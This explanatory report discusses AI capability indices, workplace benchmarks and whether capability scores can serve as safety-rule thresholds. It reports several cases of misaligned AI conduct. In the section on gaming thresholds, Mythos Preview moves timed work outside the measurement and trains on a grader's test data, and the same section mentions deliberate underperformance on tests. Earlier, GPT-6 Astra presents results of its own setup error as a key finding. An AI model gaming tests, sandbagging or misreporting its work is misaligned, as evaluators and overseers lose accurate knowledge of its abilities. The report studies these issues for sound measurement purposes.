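Simple statistics also help explain why the number of finished tasks can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. Suppose a task has ten rubric items and an AI model meets each one independently. If its chance is 65% per item, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 90% per item it will succeed 35% of the time, and at 99% it will succeed 90% of the time. Real items are not independent, so this calculation is only an illustration.

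The leading AI models did best on clearly defined work such as programming and data analysis. They did worse when they had to design an informative experiment, interpret results or pick up a pattern from examples. Open-weight models struggled even with the clearly defined work.

Some of the failures would be hard to spot without checking the work closely. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the other models' abilities. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but crammed too much information into its chart, while an Epoch AI designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

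Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If it had stayed as a twelfth task and the leaders had earned full marks on it, their average would have risen only to 68%, but they would have completed one task instead of none. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unable to do the work.

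In November, Hong reported that none of six AI models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard on Epoch AI's work tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* had advertised GPT-6.2 Astra as producing professional work that matches industry standards. Both claims could be true, because a document can follow an industry's conventions and still fall short of what a particular employer wants.

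### Does the index rank AI models correctly for work?

| AI model | ECI | Result on Epoch AI's work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | About 65% of rubric items |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | About 65% of rubric items |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 174 | Below the employee standard |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | Below the employee standard |

The October results broadly agree with the index. The two leaders on the work tasks were at or near the top of the ECI, and the open-weight models did worse. Mantell and Stewart report a similar ranking in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's specialised index.

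GPT-6 Astra's lead of three ECI points over Fable 5.1 did not show up in the work results. But that lead is worth at most six percentage points on a benchmark like WeirdML, and 11 tasks are too few to detect such a small difference. If the gap between two models typically varies by 20 percentage points from task to task, the average gap over 11 tasks has a standard error of about six points, which is as large as the difference.

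Rankings also depend on the kind of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. An employer who needed a model for programming could therefore choose the wrong one by following the overall ranking, even if that ranking was correct.

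### Freelance projects and professional tasks

Epoch AI's tasks come from one small research organisation. Two larger tests cover much more of the economy: the Remote Labor Index, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, and GDPval, from OpenAI. In early 2026, they gave almost opposite impressions of how close AI was to human level. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares their designs.

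| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients | 1,320 tasks that professionals devised |
| Type of work | Mostly multimedia, such as product animation and web design | Mostly research and writing, in 44 occupations |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Comparison | The freelancer's original work | A professional's work |
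| Best result in February 2026 | 4% | 74% |

The Remote Labor Index tests AI models on old projects supplied by experienced freelancers on the platform Upwork. One project, which took the freelancer 60 hours, required a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of the earbuds' features. The AI gets the client's brief and the input files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

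Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience supplied the tasks in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). One task is to prepare a quote for a buyer of medical equipment, using a spreadsheet of prices. Experts compare the AI model's output with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of the comparisons and tied 14%, which add up to the 74%.

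If a tie counts as half a win, human level on such a test is 50%, not 100%. Two equally good professionals would each win about half of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 67% by this measure, well above human level. Similarly, on the Remote Labor Index, a second freelancer of equal skill would match or beat the original work at least half the time, but not always. The best AI model did so only 4% of the time, which is still far below human level.

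A win also doesn't show that the work was good enough to use. An AI model could write the better report in three cases out of four and make a serious mistake in the fourth. Epoch AI's rubric sets a fixed standard, so an AI model can beat a person's work and still fail to meet it.

Different AI models don't explain the gap between the two tests. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the 4% on the Remote Labor Index, and its results on a separate version of GDPval, run by Artificial Analysis, suggest that it might score above 74% on the official version.

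Longer tasks may explain part of the difference, but length alone is a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. Tasks in a third test, APEX-Agents, take bankers, consultants and lawyers only about two hours, yet Opus 4.6 scored 30%. APEX-Agents fills the AI model's workspace with irrelevant files, and its tasks were revised to make them harder for AI. GDPval's tasks take more than three times as long but come with only the necessary information.

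The type of output probably matters more. GDPval mostly requires documents and spreadsheets, while the Remote Labor Index requires videos, drawings and 3D models. Epoch AI cites METR's finding that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. A five-hour horizon would shrink to between three and eight minutes.

Limited time and tools also held the AI models back. At first they had one hour per project and little of the software they needed, and some used a Linux computer that could not run Photoshop. Even after later upgrades gave the models more time and software, Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%.

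Scale AI examined hundreds of failed submissions from the original test. In 45.6% of them, the quality was below what a client would accept from a professional. In 35.7%, files were incomplete or damaged, such as videos that stopped early or empty folders. Manus, the best agent at the time, completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six, and earned $1,720. That is less than $300 per project, about half the average price of $600, so the projects it completed were mostly cheaper ones.

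The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the best result had risen to 16.1% by July 2026. Claude Fable 5 achieved this score, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

### Why benchmark results run ahead of work

Benchmark makers choose tasks that separate AI models from one another, and Hong and colleagues point out that such tests are a poor guide to how AI compares with people. The difficulty setting also matters. In Epoch AI's tests on the card-based video game Slay the Spire, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic setting but 17% at the hardest, where the best human players win an estimated 85%. A benchmark that used only the basic setting would not show how far the model falls short of those players.

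A second reason is that benchmark makers prefer tasks they can grade easily. *Self-Building Benchmarks* (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) used AI to write exams for particular occupations and found that text-only exams, without tools, could cover just 7% of those occupations' tasks. Even the Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results judges can assess by looking or listening.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Epoch AI's October results fit this description, as do METR's findings that AI models could finish very long technical tasks but could not design a useful evaluation. If the gap keeps growing, an index based mostly on checkable tasks will overstate progress on open-ended work more each year.

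In February, Ho expected AI models to have a time horizon of about one day by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached about a working week, but it failed all 11 of Epoch AI's tasks. Progress on well-defined software tasks was faster than expected, but it did not carry over to the less defined parts of the research staff's work.

Training towards the tests could also raise benchmark scores without improving an AI model's work. Hong and colleagues compare this to a school that teaches to an exam. Such training has probably affected some benchmark results, but there is little direct evidence of how much it contributes to the gap between benchmarks and jobs. GDPval could be used to check for this, because OpenAI has published 220 of its tasks and kept 1,100 private. A model trained on the published tasks should do better on those than on the private ones.

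Familiarity with a test doesn't always explain a high score. Slay the Spire is almost ten years old, so Epoch AI also tested AI models on its 2026 sequel, which they have less information about. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its games at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's. Top players win about 95%. The AI model evidently played the newer game reasonably well, but far less well than the best people.

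Missing context is a fourth explanation. An employee learns from colleagues what a client dislikes or why an earlier project failed, while tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index come with all the necessary information in their instructions and files. Patwardhan and colleagues found that AI models did better on GDPval when they had more context, more reasoning effort and better supporting software. An employer who gives an AI model less information than a benchmark does should expect worse results. But context can't be the whole explanation, because Fable 5.1 made its cluttered chart even with many examples of the right style.

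### From doing tasks to holding a job

Even an AI model that could complete every task in these tests might not be able to replace an employee. Benchmark tasks usually end when the AI model submits its work. In a job, a client may change the request halfway through, or a manager may ask for something that conflicts with another project. Brand and Burnham therefore expect AI models with very high scores on these tests to change jobs rather than remove them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

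Epoch AI gives the example of its podcast, for which staff prepare interview questions. Even if an AI model wrote better questions, staff would still have to understand the answers and ask good follow-up questions. When AI takes over one task, another that nobody had thought to test may then limit how much of the job it can do. Ho gave AI models even odds of completing all three February tasks by early 2029 but expected to keep his job for several years after that.

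Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. Mollick excludes most jobs from this definition because using a computer is only one part of them, so an AI model could meet it without being able to do the whole of many jobs.

Slow economic effects are weak evidence that AI models lack ability. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that people and organisations adapt slowly, and that this will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. A company may leave a capable AI model unused because its records are on paper or its managers don't trust the output. Tests that judge an AI model's work by an employer's own standard avoid this problem because they don't depend on whether anyone has adopted the model.

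### Work results that rise with the index

Benchmark scores and job performance can still be related despite the gap between them. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in about nine months, while the record ECI score also rose. The upgraded tools can't explain most of the increase, because Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 4% in February, after the upgrade.

The increase from 2.5% to 16.1% is a 7.5-fold increase in the odds. If the odds kept growing at the same pace, the best AI model would match or beat the freelancer's work on half the projects in early 2027. Two results are a weak basis for a forecast, but they show that a low score on a work test can rise quickly.

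A comparison of two OpenAI models also links the index to practical work. OpenAI reports scores of 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. The time per task fell from about 75 minutes to 40. In Lee's analysis, the two models scored 162 and 166 on the ECI. A four-point increase on the ECI multiplies the odds of success on WeirdML by 1.38, and the odds of success on OSWorld 2.0 rose by almost exactly that factor. The close match is partly luck, but the higher ECI score would predict an improvement.

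*Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (Hughes and Alexander, 2026) tested AI models on 40 complete projects instead of separate steps. The most recent models mostly did well on the structured parts, although results varied considerably between models. In a smaller example, Epoch AI's chart-making task, an AI model met an employer's standard and took over part of the staff's routine work.

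These results support using the index to judge which AI models are more likely to be useful, but they don't show what score an AI model needs to do a job. As with time horizons, part of the link may only reflect that newer AI models are better at most things. The record score rose from 169 to 174 without any AI model reaching Epoch AI's employee standard.

### Matching AI models to tasks by their strengths

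An employer might predict how well an AI will do a job better from a profile of its strengths and weaknesses than from a single score. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a high jumper. A coach who knows that an athlete can clear two metres can predict that they will fail at three, but knowing that the athlete has cleared 85% of all attempts is little help without knowing how high the bars were.

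The August 2026 study uses 18 basic capabilities in four groups: memory, control of one's own thinking and actions, understanding objects and space, and social communication. Like the demand scales of Zhou and colleagues, it rates benchmark questions from 0 to 5 for how much of each capability they require. The team estimated profiles for six AI systems from their results on those questions. It also asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each capability was for their work. A system's suitability for a task then depends on its levels in the capabilities that matter most.

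The AI systems' strengths varied more across capabilities than across model families. This supports using profiles, because two AI systems with similar overall scores may share a serious weakness that neither score would show. A predictable weakness is also easier to manage, because an employer can assign the affected tasks to people. If mistakes are unpredictable, somebody has to check everything.

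Prunty and colleagues validated their method on simulated test-takers whose capabilities they had set. This shows that the method can recover a known profile, but not that the profile predicts success at work better than a single number does. To compare the two, researchers could predict each AI model's rubric score on each of the 11 tasks in Epoch AI's test, once from its profile and once from its ECI score, and see which predictions were closer.

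The employees' answers suggest that the advantage may be small for some decisions, because workplace activities turned out to need much the same core capabilities. If the weights are similar across jobs, the weighted scores will rank AI systems in almost the same order for every job, much as a single index does.

Strengths can also cancel out weaknesses in the suitability score, as they can in the AGI definition's total. If five capabilities are equally important, a system with four at level 5 and one at level 0 gets the same score as one at level 4 in all five, even if the task requires at least level 2 in each. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to choose which AI systems to try out, not to replace a trial on the actual work.

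## Can a safety rule use a score as its threshold?

A safety rule often has to apply before release, when a developer or government decides whether an AI model needs stricter safeguards. The rule could use a score as its threshold, for example by requiring extra tests for every model above 170 on the ECI. Anthropic and Google have both used composite indices in safety assessments, but to check whether progress was speeding up rather than to enforce a maximum score.

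### Anthropic's index

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, called the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's report on an AI model's tests and risks. The AECI applies Epoch AI's original method to about 300 AI models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Only a few AI models and benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones, so an error in those few can shift all of Anthropic's models relative to everyone else's. The internal benchmarks also change the mix of skills that the score reflects.

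Anthropic uses the AECI to detect acceleration. It fits one straight line to the Anthropic models that set a new high before a chosen date and another to those that did so after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. With three different dates, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. Anthropic's safety threshold was AI doubling the pace of progress, so the choice of date alone could put the ratio above or below 2.

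To check the result, Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and AI models. It also repeated the fit for each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had at first looked like a break in the trend. But most benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score uncertain, and Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks.

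Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, since a steeper slope doesn't show what caused it. Staff attributed the gains they could identify to human research. The slope also reflected work done with earlier AI models rather than Mythos Preview. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests other explanations for the steeper slope, including chance, more training compute and Anthropic catching up after a slow period.

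The index led Anthropic to ask further questions, but the company based its decision mainly on daily use, in which Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing its researchers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, made that judgement.

### When the threshold is a factor of two

By autumn, the dispute was about whether the pace of progress had doubled. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. In a private version of its August report, the company considered it plausible that the pace had already more than doubled. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

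A difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices in the analysis gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Including all developers' AI models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

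Outsiders can't check most of the remaining evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

The cause of the acceleration is as uncertain as its rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. One check is to compare researchers' productivity gains with the gain needed to double overall progress. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic calculated that doubling progress would require roughly ten times that gain, or about 40-fold.

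Cotra (2026) gives a much lower estimate than Anthropic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, improving training methods two to three times faster requires four to nine times as much research work. Cotra raises this to about ten times because improvements get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a 12-fold gain from their internal AI models, which is enough by Cotra's estimate but far too little by Anthropic's.

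Crossing the threshold would not by itself make an AI model dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, but agrees with the company that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

### Google's steady index

By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported in October that Google's internal index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code. Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development.

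In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That can be true even if the overall pace of progress is steady, because if improvements are getting harder to find, AI may be doing much more of the work just to maintain that pace. We therefore can't use a steady index to rule out a large contribution from AI, or Anthropic's steeper index to prove one.

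### What existing rules name instead

Anthropic's scaling policy of July 2026 sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. The threshold depends on the rate of progress and its cause, and no AECI score triggers it.

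Other thresholds refer to particular tasks. In one test, Mythos Preview had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Anthropic equated passing 90% of the complex checks with 40 hours of work, and Mythos Preview passed 77.2%. Google assesses its AI models against critical capability levels in areas such as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, and chemical and biological weapons.

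Laws often use training compute as the threshold. Under the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶. The European Commission can also consider benchmark results when deciding whether to place a model under the stricter rules, but the Act sets no threshold score.

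None of these rules uses index points, though they are only some of the rules in force. Compute is practical for a law because it has a true zero and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But as training methods improve, a given capability takes less compute to reach. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, as in the median estimate of Ho and colleagues, an AI model trained with 10²⁴ calculations next year could match one that needs 10²⁵ today and stay below the legal limit. The main attraction of a capability score is that a threshold based on it would keep applying to the same level of capability as training methods improve.

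Task thresholds also become less useful as models improve. Mythos Preview and its recent predecessors had passed almost all of Anthropic's automated research thresholds, and Anthropic did not use those results for its decision.

### A cut at 142

Suppose a rule requires extra testing for every AI model with an ECI of at least 142. The table applies this threshold to scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

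| AI model | ECI | 90% interval | Score at least 142? | Whole interval above 142? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 141.5 | 138.6–142.8 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 141.97 | 140.0–143.4 | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (May 2025) | 142.3 | 140.1–143.5 | Yes | No |
| o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's o1 scores above the threshold of 142, but much of its uncertainty interval lies below it. If the uncertainty below its score follows half of a bell curve, there is roughly a one in four chance that its true score is under 142. The rule would also cover Gemini 2.5 Flash but not DeepSeek-R1, although their scores are only a third of a point apart. That difference changes the expected result on WeirdML by less than one percentage point.

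The rule could account for the uncertainty, but somebody would have to decide whether unnecessary testing or a missed danger is worse. If the whole interval must lie above 142, few AI models will face unnecessary tests, but the rule will miss o1 and first cover Gemini 2.5 Pro, released three and a half months later. If only part of the interval must reach 142, the rule also covers o3-mini, whose score is below the cut. This stricter version makes more sense when extra testing is a small burden and a missed danger would do serious harm.

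Refitting the scores can also change which models the rule covers. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.1 in this data set and 154.0 in another from Epoch AI. A downward shift of the same size would lower o1's score to 141.7, below the rule's threshold.

Legislators could avoid such changes by naming a fixed version of the index. But a fixed version can't add harder benchmarks, so it would gradually lose its ability to measure new AI models. Legislators could instead allow refits and state that a model stays covered once it has crossed the threshold. That would protect against later downward revisions, but not against an initial score that was too low.

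Even a perfectly stable score would not justify a threshold of 142. Education panels set a cut score by asking what a borderline pupil should be able to do. A safety panel would have to show that AI models above 142 make some harm substantially more likely than models below it. To show this, the panel would need results on dangerous tasks for models on both sides of the cut, and once it had them it might not need the general score.

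### Specialised AI models

A general score is especially weak evidence about a specialised AI model. Epoch AI warns that such a model may score low despite being very capable in its field. A model built to break into computer networks could therefore fall below a threshold set on a general score, while a strong mathematics model with no unusual hacking ability could exceed it.

Epoch AI's separate Cyber ECI partly addresses this problem. It includes cybersecurity benchmarks that are not part of the general index, whereas Epoch AI's mathematics and software scores use only benchmarks from that index. A model with enough cybersecurity results can get a Cyber ECI score even if it has too few results for a general one.

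Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on this index, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. A regulator concerned about hacking would learn more from this gap than from either model's general score.

The result also depended on the version tested. Epoch AI plotted an early internal version of Mythos Preview and a much stronger one from April, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations to help them secure their software. A rule that relied on a test of the early version would have underestimated the version those organisations used. A specialised score also still needs to be linked to harm, because a seven-month lead doesn't show which real networks an AI model could break into.

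### Gaming the threshold

Developers usually want high scores, and Epoch AI acknowledges that they may publish the results that make their models look best. To counter this, Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards.

A safety threshold could reverse developers' usual incentive to score high. A developer with an AI model near the threshold could publish only the model's weaker results, run it with little reasoning effort, or withhold so many results that it gets no score. A workable rule would need an outside tester to choose the benchmarks and run the model at its strongest settings.

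The AI model may also distort a test. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview had to make training code run faster, and it moved the work outside the timed part of the program. In a forecasting test, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded the affected runs, but it had to check the transcripts to find them. A model could also do badly on purpose, and Google's safety report has a section on this possibility in its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

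### Where an index helps

A safety rule can use an index to decide which models need closer testing. If a new AI model scores far above the trend, its developer could test it on dangerous tasks before release, whatever its exact score. A false alarm would then lead to some unnecessary testing rather than a ban on a harmless model. The developer would still have to test specialised models that the index might miss.

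Epoch AI dates an acceleration in ECI scores to April 2024, half a year before a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons. But Epoch AI published this analysis at least 19 months after the change, too late for a real-time warning, since its data include Gemini 3 Pro, which was released in November 2025.

Random error limits how quickly an index can show that progress has sped up. If the record score started rising by 28 points a year instead of 14, it would be 3.5 points above the old trend after three months. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 extends about 3 points on either side of its score, so a single new model above the trend would be weak evidence of a doubling at that stage. Several in a row would be more convincing.

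Research across many AI models can tolerate score errors that would be serious at a safety threshold. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used the ECI to check how outdated the AI models in academic studies were. It identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and, for the 12,668 in its main comparison, measured how far the tested models were below the best one publicly available at the time of the evaluation.

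The median gap was 10.45 ECI points, or about nine months of progress at 14 points a year, and it grew by about 4 points a year. In an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts, the conclusions were about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. A doctor or legislator who read only the abstract could mistake an old AI model's failure for a limit of current ones.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Most papers did not state when the researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated many of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a test date and covered an AI model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who reported their test dates may have been more careful than the rest, or the estimated dates may have inflated the main figure.

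Small random errors in the models' scores matter much less here because they largely average out over thousands of papers. Gringras and Salahshoor also caution that a study's conclusion may still be right despite a large gap, since the best AI model might have failed the same test. Researchers would have to repeat the study with a current AI model to find out. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting which AI model a study tested and how, including whether its reasoning mode was on.
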